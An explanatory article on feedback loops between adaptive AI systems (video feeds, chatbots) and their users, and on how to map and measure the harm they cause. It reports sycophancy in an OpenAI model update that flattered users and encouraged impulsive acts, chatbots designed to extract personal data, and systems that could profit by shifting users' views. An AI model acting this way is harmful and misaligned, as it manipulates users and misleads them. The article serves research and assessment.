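# Feedback loops between adaptive AI interfaces and their users: how to find, measure and interrupt the social harm they can cause

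## What these feedback loops are and why testing the model alone can miss them

Many digital products adapt to their users, who in turn change in response to what the products show them. When these changes drive each other, they form a feedback loop, and an effect too small to notice in the first round can be large by the hundredth. Video feeds and chatbots both contain such loops. Researchers study them because some seem able to harm people even when every video or reply would pass a safety check.

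When a person on TikTok watches a cooking video to the end and flicks past the next four, the app records how long each video stayed on screen. The ranking software uses those times to estimate the person's tastes, and the next batch is likely to contain more cooking. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with automated accounts. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching the cooking videos in full and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, against 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%. The accounts followed a script and had no tastes for the feed to change, so the experiment tested only the half of the loop in which the feed adapts to the user.

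*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives an invented example of a feedback loop with a chatbot. A user asks whether a disagreement proves that nobody else deserves trust. The chatbot acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible reading of events. The user accepts that reading and adds detail, and the next reply builds on both. After many sessions, the user may find it harder to consider other explanations, even though each reply was courteous and broke no rule.

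Both products are adaptive systems, meaning their later output depends on how users reacted to their earlier output. The TikTok feed is also a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will react. It bases these predictions on engagement signals, which are reactions the system records and treats as signs of interest or approval, such as watch time, a like or a further message. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong signal, and tells users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

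The interface is everything through which a user receives the output and reacts to it, from buttons and autoplay to typing indicators and notifications. It affects the loop by determining how output appears and which reactions the system can record. Designers call the actions a feature invites, allows or discourages its affordances. TikTok users, for instance, can reach the "Not Interested" button only through the "Share" menu or by a long press on the video. That placement discourages them from using it, so the system probably collects much more evidence of interest than of dislike.

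### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

A thermostat is the usual textbook example of feedback. It runs the heater whenever the room is colder than the setting, so a gap of two degrees shrinks to one and then to nothing. This is balancing feedback, which shrinks a change with each round. Engineers call it negative feedback, with no judgement implied. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that warmth switched the heater on, a slightly warm room would keep the heater running and get warmer until the heater reached its limit. This is reinforcing, or positive, feedback, which enlarges a change with each round.

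A feed contains both kinds of loop. Watching cooking videos brings more of them, which gives the viewer more to watch. The "Not Interested" button has the opposite effect, and it works well for those who find it. In one test by Kaplan and colleagues, cooking filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed the button. The correction did not always last. When accounts that had skipped cooking for 200 videos began to watch it again, the topic returned in all five runs. TikTok acknowledges a risk of "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos" and mixes in unrelated material to counter it.

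Neither kind of feedback is inherently harmful. A novice cook who watches, practises and then gets harder recipes benefits from a reinforcing loop. Balancing feedback can hold a bad state in place as steadily as a good one. Harm depends on which quantity grows or stays the same, and whether that serves the person.

### How a chatbot adapts to its users

Chatbots adapt through two loops that run at very different speeds. In the training loop, which takes weeks or months, users' reactions help train the next version of the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training. The company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses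 more likely. One factor in the scores is whether users like the response.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. This behaviour is called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Since the changes were released together, the effect of the ratings alone can't be determined from this episode.

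The conversation loop takes seconds. Each reply depends on the text so far, so a user's acceptance of one reply becomes part of the input for the next. The model itself stays the same. Stored memory carries this process from one conversation to another. When ChatGPT's memory appeared in 2024, it was mainly a list of things users had told it to remember. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process began compiling memories from past chats without a request in 2025, and the company rebuilt the feature around that process in June 2026. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the sources can now include files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct a summary of what the system holds, though the summary omits some of it. A separate setting controls whether personal chats may also be used to train future models.

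Memory is convenient because someone who has described their camera once can later get advice that fits it. But Li and colleagues point out that a mistaken assumption can persist in the same way as a useful preference. Evidence on whether memory increases sycophancy is limited. OpenAI saw memory make it worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

### The proxy problem

Companies can record what people do far more easily than whether it was good for them. They therefore optimise a measurable proxy, which can diverge from what people want or need. For example, video platforms used to rank videos by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. *Agentic AI* (2026) says platforms switched to watch time partly to fix this problem and partly because watch time converts directly into advertising. It is still unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better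 than clicks did.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent. A system that learns from behaviour will therefore mostly learn those reactions, even if it works exactly as its engineers intended.

Two audits found such a gap. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 survey that asked 806 Twitter users about two sets of tweets: the ten that the ranking algorithm put first, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm amplified hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it had picked. Yet Twitter's randomised experiments had shown that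 algorithmic ranking made people spend more time on the site, so by that measure the ranking was a success.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values they said they held. Posts from accounts they had chosen to follow matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with their stated values, at −0.15. Replies may explain part of this. People often reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring more posts of the same kind. That mechanism still needs a causal test. In a replication, the correlation between amplified and stated values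 was slightly positive for Republicans and negative for Democrats.

Survey answers are not necessarily the right target either. Economists have long trusted what people do over what they say, partly because stated preferences can be a poor guide to behaviour. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but users might also have seen more of what they already agreed with.

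### What a model-level assessment leaves out

A model-level assessment tests a model's outputs on chosen inputs, without the interface or repeated use by real people. Evaluators typically send the model a set of prompts and grade its replies. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, conversations over several turns, user wellbeing and child safety. An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a test for emotional reliance that checks whether replies contain material OpenAI's policies forbid. Such tests can catch a dangerous answer before any customer receives it, but they don't measure how users respond to a reply, including whether they approve of it and come back the next day.

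Test results can change considerably when people and real interfaces are involved. In *ChatBench* (2025), the accuracy gap between a large and a small model was 25 percentage points when each answered questions alone, but as little as 5 points when people worked with them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is more relevant to harm than this accuracy result. It reports large differences between how chatbots behave in the chat interface and how they behave through the API, which lets software send prompts directly and is what automated tests normally use. Most benchmarks also score only single replies, so they cannot detect a chatbot repeatedly encouraging dependence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that this is often true even of benchmarks that target human outcomes. Tests over many turns solve part of this problem.

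Tests with real users can still miss these loops. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured approval, which the training had just begun to reward more heavily. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

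### Where the claim of cascading effects comes from

In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) argued that the design of interfaces to adaptive AI can have "cascading impacts, driven by feedback loops". They reasoned that because an interface both presents output and collects the data that shape later output, a design choice can affect every round that follows. Fairness audits, studies of polarisation with fake accounts and safety benchmarks for language models all leave out this effect.

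The researchers carried out a scoping review, which maps existing work in a field without pooling its results. They searched a large computing database for work from January 2000 to February 2024 and found 295 records. They kept 17 after screening and added 10 that they already knew of or found in other sources. The 27 papers described four groups of potentially harmful design.

| Group | How it can harm | Example from the reviewed papers |
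|---|---|---|
| Traditional dark patterns | Steers people into actions they would not otherwise take | To keep chats out of ChatGPT's training without losing their chat history, users had to find a request hidden in a help page. No participant managed it. |
| Anthropomorphism | Human-like cues invite trust, attachment and disclosure | Telling users that an AI had good, evil or neutral motives changed how they treated the same model. |
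| Explainability and transparency | Missing or misleading explanations distort users' picture of the system | People associated explanations with a capable system, whatever the explanations contained. |
| Seamless design | Removes the pauses in which a person might reflect or stop | Autoplay and infinite scroll |

Only about a quarter of the papers discussed long-term effects, most only briefly. They could describe a design's immediate effects, but their claims about later or wider consequences were speculative. The cascading claim was therefore a well-argued hypothesis in 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a model from control theory to help others turn it into testable predictions. The review also can't show how common the harms are, because its search terms were phrases such as "dark pattern" and "manipulative design".

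Li and colleagues took up the argument in October 2026 and called it the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. They hold that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They warn against concluding that a product is safe for sustained use because evaluators found no unacceptable reply in a sample. Sampling long conversations does not fix this if the graders label only the final answer. It is also hard to establish what caused a harm. When a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both.

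This position paper does not claim that every system follows the course in its example. Repeated use can also strengthen learning and provide support, and studies of AI companions report momentary reductions in loneliness. Anyone who alleges harm must therefore name an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to use of the product. The paper answers the objection that long studies are expensive and delay useful products by arguing that a tool for one isolated task needs far less evidence than a persistent personal adviser.

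"Cascading" can mean growth over time in a single person, as in the example of the disagreement, or spread from individual users to groups and institutions. Assessors have to distinguish the two processes because either can occur alone. A chatbot user may become steadily surer of a false belief and tell nobody, while a ranking algorithm can show a rumour to a million people who each see it once. Lerman describes how harm can spread when an algorithm learns from many people at once, and cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that were popular early became more visible and were downloaded more, and the winning songs differed widely between identical settings. Researchers can detect growth by following the same users over time, but to detect spread they have to observe how one user's behaviour changes what others see and do.

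## Mapping the loop in a particular product

Before measuring growth or spread, an assessor has to map the loop by identifying what the user sees, which reactions the product records, and what those records change. Alongside their scoping review, Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a control-theory model called DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems), which offers a procedure for doing this. The assessor divides the product into parts, then works through five stages of questions that should end in a testable hypothesis.

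### The parts of the loop

In control theory, the thermostat in the earlier heating example is the controller, the room's temperature is the process it regulates, the heater is the actuator that carries out the controller's commands, and a built-in thermometer is the sensor that feeds the temperature back to the controller. In DECAI, the AI is the controller, the user is the process, and the interface is both actuator and sensor.

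Taken literally, this would mean that the AI regulates the user. Ibrahim and colleagues reject that reading and describe the two as working together towards an objective. They use three equations for one round of the loop. The first covers presentation:

O_actuated = f_O(O, A(d1))

O is the AI's raw output, such as a ranked list of videos. The symbol d1 is a design feature of the display, such as autoplay, and A(d1) is its affordance. The function f_O turns the raw output into what the user receives, O_actuated. The same ranked list can appear as a grid of thumbnails to choose from or as a full-screen video that is already playing, and people may react differently to each.

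The second equation covers sensing:

I_sensed = f_I(I, A(d2))

I is the user's response, d2 is a design feature at the point where the product collects that response, and I_sensed is what the product records. I_sensed can differ greatly from I. If someone watches a video for 20 seconds in disgust, the product may record the 20 seconds but not the disgust.

The third equation produces the next output:

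O(t+1) = f_AI(O(t), α·I_sensed(t))

Here t is the round number, and f_AI represents the AI, which combines its latest output with the newly recorded input. The coefficient α sets the weight of that input. If α were zero, the input would have no effect and there would be no loop. The first round has no user reactions to draw on, so the system starts from preferences the user has entered, third-party information such as cookies and location, or a default.

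No equation describes how a user who receives O_actuated arrives at I. The functions also have no specified form, so nobody can calculate from them alone whether an effect will grow. They are most useful as a checklist of places where a design choice can affect the loop.

### Affordances from "demand" to "refuse"

Affordances are easy to confuse with features and outcomes. A button on a website is a feature. Its affordance is that it prompts users to click, and the outcome might be that they submit a form.

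Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, responded to the criticism that affordance theory falsely assumed that an object either affords an action or does not. They distinguished six mechanisms: objects can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse. An early version of the typology on The Society Pages, a social science site, compares a wooden fence around a property with a rope, which also marks the boundary but which anyone can step over.

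DECAI arranges the six mechanisms on one scale of intensity. Each affordance combines an intensity with a user action, so an assessor who writes "encourages" also has to say what the interface encourages people to do.

| Intensity | Effect on the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Strongest push towards it | A pop-up that blocks the feed until the user answers |
| Encourage | Moderate push | Autoplay, for watching another video |
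| Request | Mild suggestion | A line under a chatbot's reply inviting a rating |
| Allow | Neutral permission | A text box that accepts a question on any subject |
| Discourage | Moderate resistance | A "not interested" button inside the share menu |
| Refuse | Strongest resistance | A chat window with no way to edit a sent message |

The single scale simplifies the early typology, in which requests and demands come from the object, while allowing and encouraging respond to something the user already wants to do. An assessor may want to keep that distinction, since it separates products that help people do what they came for from those that prompt them to do something else.

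Affordances also vary from person to person. Davis said in an interview (Laddapong, 2021, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*) that her framework covers how technologies afford and "for whom and under what circumstances". For example, hiding a button hardly discourages someone who already knows the shortcut.

### The five stages

The first three stages cover a single round of the loop, and the last two cover many rounds.

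1. Describe the user's condition. DECAI has five headings for this: cognitive ability, technical proficiency, knowledge of the subject, the context of use, and psychological or emotional state.
2. List the design features that present output and those that collect input, and give the affordances of each. Then choose one feature to assess.
3. Work out the immediate effect of those affordances on this user's behaviour and welfare.
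4. Ask how the effect might change over repeated rounds. Ibrahim and colleagues write the affordance as A(d,t) to show that it can vary with time. They suggest that, without outside intervention or a change in the user's condition, reinforcing feedback strengthens an affordance in its original direction, so that a design which encourages an action may come to demand it.
5. Find out how often each part updates. A product may present output, record reactions and process the records on three different schedules, and usually only its developer knows all three.

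The suggestion in stage four is itself an assumption to test. People also get bored, learn where the settings are, or leave.

### A feed with a hidden "not interested" button

One of the two worked cases in the DECAI paper concerns young people using a video feed such as TikTok's. Ibrahim and colleagues choose two user conditions for stage one: many young users are emotionally impressionable, and many know too little about a subject to judge a video by more than surface features such as the popularity of its source.

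In stage two, autoplay and infinite scroll encourage longer sessions and let people signal interest just by watching. Missing or minimal "sponsored" labels discourage viewers from considering what the creator stands to gain. On the input side, suggested search terms encourage users to explore a topic they have just seen. The placement of the "Not Interested" button discourages them from rejecting a topic, and Ibrahim and colleagues choose this button for closer study.

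For stage three, suppose a 15-year-old keeps receiving videos about extreme dieting. They upset her, but she often watches to the end. Her response, I, is mostly rejection. If she doesn't know about the button, I_sensed is a completed view. The ranking software treats that as interest and includes more dieting videos in the next batch.

In stage four, the assessor asks whether this continues or whether the user eventually gets annoyed enough to look for the button. Stage five requires information from TikTok about when it updates its estimates, although Kaplan and colleagues saw feeds change considerably within 200 videos.

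The example assumes that pressing the button changes the recommendations and that hiding it stops people from pressing it. Each claim needs its own evidence.

For TikTok, the best evidence on the first claim comes from the automated accounts described earlier. Kaplan and colleagues copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. Their main experiment had 15 runs across cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, some accounts watched every video on the topic and then pressed the button, while comparison accounts skipped such videos. The accounts that pressed the button still received significantly fewer videos on the topic in 10 runs, so the button can outweigh the viewing that came before it. When accounts stopped pressing the button and just watched, the topic returned in 5 runs, compared with 11 for accounts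 that had only skipped.

Real people get weaker results, at least on YouTube. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (September 2022) is based on data from 22,722 volunteers, contributed through a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the watch history. The fifth group had a placebo button that sent nothing, and the sixth saw no extra button.

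Research assistants then judged about 40,000 pairs of videos. Each pair contained a video that someone had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to them, and it counted as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that even the best control prevented less than half of these bad recommendations. According to Engadget, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%, removing a video from the history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

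Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found almost the opposite for the same button. In August 2022 they ran 139 automated accounts. Each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then used a single method 40 times to try to remove the topic. "Not interested" worked best, cutting the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average. For accounts that only refreshed the page, the share rose 32%, which was not statistically significant. No method significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

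The gap between 11% and 88% is probably mostly due to differences in what the two experiments measured. The automated accounts rejected one topic repeatedly and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers could reject anything and then go on watching similar videos. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside playing videos, where both experiments found the controls less effective. The 11% is therefore a better guide to ordinary use. The 88% is closer to what a very persistent user could achieve on the homepage, and it is based on only five accounts for each topic.

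YouTube also disputed what the buttons are for. Its spokesperson, quoted by 9to5Google, said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Some of what Mozilla counted as failure may be deliberate, but a user who wants no more dieting videos still can't use the button to stop them.

The evidence for the second claim, that hiding the button reduces its use, is weaker. Rejecting a recommendation took at least two clicks in YouTube's own design and one with Mozilla's button. Participants with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference became significant. That exclusion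 weakens the result because it selects participants by the behaviour being tested. Lack of awareness is still plausibly part of the problem. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

None of these researchers moved TikTok's button and then followed real users' feeds, so the complete chain from button placement to recommendations remains untested. To test it, researchers could ask new users which topics they do not want to see, then randomly give half of them a visible "Not Interested" button next to the like button. The hypothesis is that after four weeks the unwanted topics will fill a smaller share of that half's feeds. The comparison has to include everyone, whether or not they pressed the button. If the shares differ by less than a margin set in advance, the hypothesis is wrong, even if people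 with the visible button pressed it more.

### A chatbot with human-like cues

The second case in the DECAI paper is a person asking a chatbot for medical advice. Many such users know little about how language models work and cannot judge the medical content of a reply. The case examines human-like cues, such as a profile picture of a person, a typing indicator, or language that refers to feelings. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, these cues allow users to engage socially and develop the kind of trust they would place in a human, and they encourage sensitive disclosures. A chat window that does not let users edit their input may discourage disclosure and so counteract the effect of these cues.

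The predicted immediate effects are that users reveal their medical history and examine wrong answers less critically. Over time, the chatbot might seem more mechanical as users become familiar with it, or its language might make it seem more like a person. The loop can run within seconds, when a disclosure influences the next reply, and again weeks later, if the chatbot retrieves that disclosure from stored memory.

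A chatbot records what people type but has no direct measure of their trust, so trust enters the loop only if it changes their messages. In the proposed loop, human-like cues lead someone to share more, the extra detail makes the next reply more personal, and that reply encourages further sharing. Trust could also cause harm outside this loop, for instance if someone acts on bad advice without telling the chatbot.

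Experiments support some of these links better than others. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to versions of one chatbot that differed in two sets of cues. The first set was a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and varying response speeds. The second was an instruction to be warm and ask social follow-up questions. Each version had one set, both or neither. On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both sets about 0.4 points more human-like than the version with neither.

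They did not trust it more. In a game where participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, the average barely differed between the two versions. But engagement rose by a quarter of a standard deviation. Users and chatbot both wrote more, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call a self-reinforcing feedback loop. That is plausible, but the follow-up questions alone could have lengthened the conversations. Responses also seemed to vary by country. Human-like design increased self-reported trust among Brazilians, while one version reduced it among Japanese participants. These results are exploratory because only about 100 people used each version in each country.

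These conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, where trusting a chatbot carries little risk. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) studied financial advice with 1,256 participants. People who saw the adviser as more human-like trusted it more and, through that trust, perceived less risk in following its recommendations. But while seeing the system as human-like went with lower perceived risk among participants who knew little about finance, it went with higher perceived risk among those who knew a lot. An average over both groups would hide this difference, which is why DECAI begins with the user's condition. The finding is partly correlational because experimenters can assign a design but can't control how human it seems to each person. People who readily see chatbots as human may simply be more trusting.

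In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), about a quarter of participants revealed personal information in a form, while more than nine in ten did so with either of the study's two most successful chatbots. Both chatbots were built to extract personal information and actively pursued it, so the result shows how much a conversation designed for that purpose can draw out, but it cannot isolate the effect of a name or a typing indicator.

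A better test of the cues would hold the model and its instructions constant and change only the display. Researchers would randomly assign people seeking health advice to a plain window or to one with a human name, a photograph and a typing indicator. They would count the personal details people volunteered beyond what their question required. The hypothesis is that people volunteer more in the second window and the gap widens over several sessions. A gap that stayed the same would refute the claim of a reinforcing loop, though the cues would still have an immediate effect. Both parts of the hypothesis would be wrong if there were no meaningful gap.

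### Common mistakes and limits

A usable entry states how users react, what the app records and how that record changes the next output, so evidence could show any of the three to be wrong. A list of features such as "autoplay, infinite scroll, hidden rejection button" describes the screen but doesn't show how the loop works. A usable entry would be "Because rejecting a video takes extra steps, users finish videos they dislike, and the app records completed views that make similar videos more likely."

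The opposite mistake is to draw a loop where no information returns to the system. A missing "sponsored" label can mislead a viewer, but if nothing the viewer does in response affects the ranking, the harm does not build up through feedback. The missing label may still deserve fixing as an ordinary design fault.

Some maps describe a feature by the outcome that still has to be tested. Calling a feature "addictive scrolling" assumes that it is addictive, whereas writing "the next video starts without a tap" describes what it does and leaves the question of addiction open. Ibrahim and colleagues judge designs by their effects, whatever the designers intended, so assessors have to measure those effects but don't have to prove bad intentions.

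Ibrahim and colleagues set DECAI's control objective as minimising harm to the user. This is a reasonable aim for an assessment, but the product may be optimised for something else. A feed that optimises watch time will not necessarily correct itself when unhappy users keep watching. The map should therefore record what the system optimises separately from the harm the assessor wants to prevent.

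The model also covers only one person and one AI system, so it can't represent a video that spreads because thousands of other people watched it, or a chatbot that changes after training on other users' ratings. Even a detailed, finished map contains only hypotheses. *Evaluating Harms from Design Patterns in AI Interfaces*, a shorter workshop paper by Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, calls DECAI a starting point and warns that assessors may struggle to isolate effects, pay for long studies and choose a "neutral" design for comparison. In the chatbot example, a window without a name or a photograph is also a design, and people may hold back because it feels cold.

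## Calculating whether an effect grows, settles or fades

A finished DECAI map cannot show how large an effect will become. The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that every round multiplies the current departure from normal by the same factor. That assumption fails for large changes, but it shows what an assessor needs to measure.

Take the 15-year-old whose feed is filling with videos about extreme dieting, and suppose she receives 100 videos a day. Let d(t) be the topic's share of her feed on day t, in percentage points above a baseline, such as the share she would get if the system ignored her reactions. Then

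d(t+1) = g·d(t) + u

The loop gain g is the factor by which one full round of the loop multiplies a change. The constant u is a push that arrives every day whatever she does, for example because the system adds one dieting video to the feed of every teenager like her.

With a daily push of 1 point and a loop gain of 0.5, her feed is 1 point above the baseline after the first day. On the second day, half of that carries over and the new push adds 1 point, making 1.5. On the third day it is 1.75. The increases keep shrinking, and the total approaches 2 points. Setting d(t+1) equal to d(t) gives the level where it settles, u/(1−g). At a gain of 0.9, the same push settles at 10 points.

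| Loop gain | After 2 days | After 7 days | After 30 days | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 30 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 164 | No limit |

The loop is reinforcing when the gain exceeds 1. When the gain is between 0 and 1, each round shrinks any single change, but the effect of a continuing push can still build up to many times the size of the push. If the push stops, the deviation fades, halving every day at a gain of 0.5 and about every week at 0.9.

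Short experiments can easily miss the difference between gains of 0.5 and 0.9. After two days the effects are 1.5 and 1.9 points, and ordinary variation between users could hide that gap. After a week, the product with the higher gain has reached only about half of its eventual effect. A round may be one reply or one training run instead of a day, so seven rounds can take minutes or years.

Estimates of the eventual effect are least reliable when the gain is close to 1. If an assessor measures a gain of 0.9, give or take 0.05, the eventual effect could be anywhere between 6.7 and 20 points. Averaging the gain across users is also misleading. Suppose half of all users have a gain of 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The average gain of 0.7 would give an effect of 3.3 points, but the effects in the two groups are 2 and 10 points, which average 6.

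### How autoplay could raise the gain

The loop gain is the product of the links around the loop. The first link in this example is how many extra dieting videos the girl finishes for each extra one she is shown, and the second is how many more the ranking software adds for each extra one she finishes.

Suppose she finishes half of the extra videos without autoplay, because she often doesn't tap on them, and 90% with it. If the software responds to each extra completed view with one extra dieting video the next day, autoplay raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.9. This 80% rise in her completion rate makes the eventual effect five times as large.

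These numbers are invented, but assessors could measure real ones. Switching autoplay off for randomly chosen users would let them measure the first link, and automated accounts like those of Kaplan and colleagues could do the same for the second.

### Why the line fails far from the baseline

At a gain of 1.1, the table gives 164 extra points after 30 days, but a feed cannot be more than 100% dieting videos. The gain may fall well before the feed reaches that limit, because the system runs out of suitable videos or the girl gets bored. The gain can also rise as the deviation grows, for example if a topic becomes important to someone only after they have seen a lot of it. A gain measured near the baseline therefore shows whether a small change will start to grow, but not how large it will become.

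*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a loop whose effect grows faster and faster at first, then levels off. In its model, one chatbot user chooses between a false view and a true one, and the loop pushes the user further in whichever direction they already lean. The strength of this push is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user responds to flattery, so the loop breaks if the user is indifferent to flattery, however sycophantic the chatbot is. The user's own doubt pulls them back, weakly at first and then with steeply increasing force as they approach certainty.

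If the push is weaker than a threshold, the user drifts back to being undecided. Above the threshold, being undecided is unstable, and a tiny initial lean determines which view the user ends up holding. With one set of values from the paper, the threshold is 1, and a push of 2 leaves the user about 90% confident in one view or the other. That figure depends on the shape Ghosh and colleagues assumed for the user's doubt, which they did not fit to data from real people.

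### When interests run to an extreme

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked under what conditions a feed would drive someone's interests to an extreme. They distinguished two effects that people often confuse: echo chambers, in which repeated exposure changes a person's interests, and filter bubbles, in which the system selects only limited content.

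To study the echo chamber alone, they imagined a system that shows the same item forever. In the simplest version, the user's interest follows the straight-line equation above, so by the same rule it settles if the gain is between −1 and 1 and grows exponentially if the gain is greater than 1. If the gain is below −1, the interest swings between liking and disliking, more widely each time.

Real reactions are partly random, so Jiang and colleagues also proved two results for interests that move in random steps. The first concerns weak degeneracy, which means that interest will eventually exceed any limit. This happens if there is a level above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Even an interest that wanders up and down with no tendency to grow meets this condition, so weak degeneracy alone is poor evidence of a harmful loop.

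Strong degeneracy means that interest goes to one extreme and stays there. The analysis adds two conditions for this case: no single step can exceed a fixed size, and once interest is far enough from the middle, the average step must carry it further out by at least some minimum amount. An assessor who suspects runaway narrowing should look for that outward drift by checking whether people who already watch a lot of a topic become keener with each further video or tire of it.

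The recommender affects how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. The user's interest in an item rose by a small fixed amount with each click and fell when the user saw the item but didn't click. They compared five ways of choosing the items, and all except random selection soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Better predictions sped up the narrowing, since a system that knew the user's current interests perfectly narrowed faster than two that had to learn them from clicks.

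Adding a little randomness to the perfect predictor sped up the narrowing, because the system found items whose appeal grew faster, while adding more slowed it down. The best remedy was to keep exploring at random and add new items at a steady rate, which limits how often any one item appears. The simulated users' interests were bound to run away, so these results can show how quickly that happens under different designs, but not whether it happens with real users.

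### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the slower loop in which a company retrains a model on data that earlier versions have influenced. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

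Suppose the company retrains repeatedly, each time choosing the model with the lowest error on the data its predecessor produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a single model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. γ and β describe the error function that training minimises. A large γ means the function curves steeply around one clear minimum, and a small β means its slope changes only gradually with the model and the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain. The condition keeps this limit below 1.

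One of their examples, slightly simplified, is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Its chance of landing heads is 60%, plus 0.3 percentage points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A model trained before anyone has published a forecast predicts 60%. Publishing that forecast raises the true chance to 63%. The retrained model then predicts 63%, which raises the chance to 63.9%. With repeated retraining, the excess over 50% settles at u/(1−g), where the push u is 10 and the gain g is 0.3, which gives about 14.3 points.

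If the condition fails, retraining can oscillate or diverge, though it may still settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee holds only if all three of its assumptions do. Large neural networks generally violate the assumption of a single, steep minimum, so the theorem doesn't prove that the training loop of a modern feed or chatbot will settle.

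A loop that settles can be harmful too. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest prediction error after release of any available model. Even a feed that predicts a teenager's viewing almost perfectly could have settled into showing her dieting videos.

### Following users or profiting from changing them

In the coin example, a forecast of 75% has a lower error than the one retraining settles on. It raises the true chance of heads only to 67.5%, so it is an overestimate, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining never finds this forecast because it fits the model to existing data without accounting for how the model changes that data. A system that accounted for its own influence could find it, and would then reduce its error by making the coin more lopsided.

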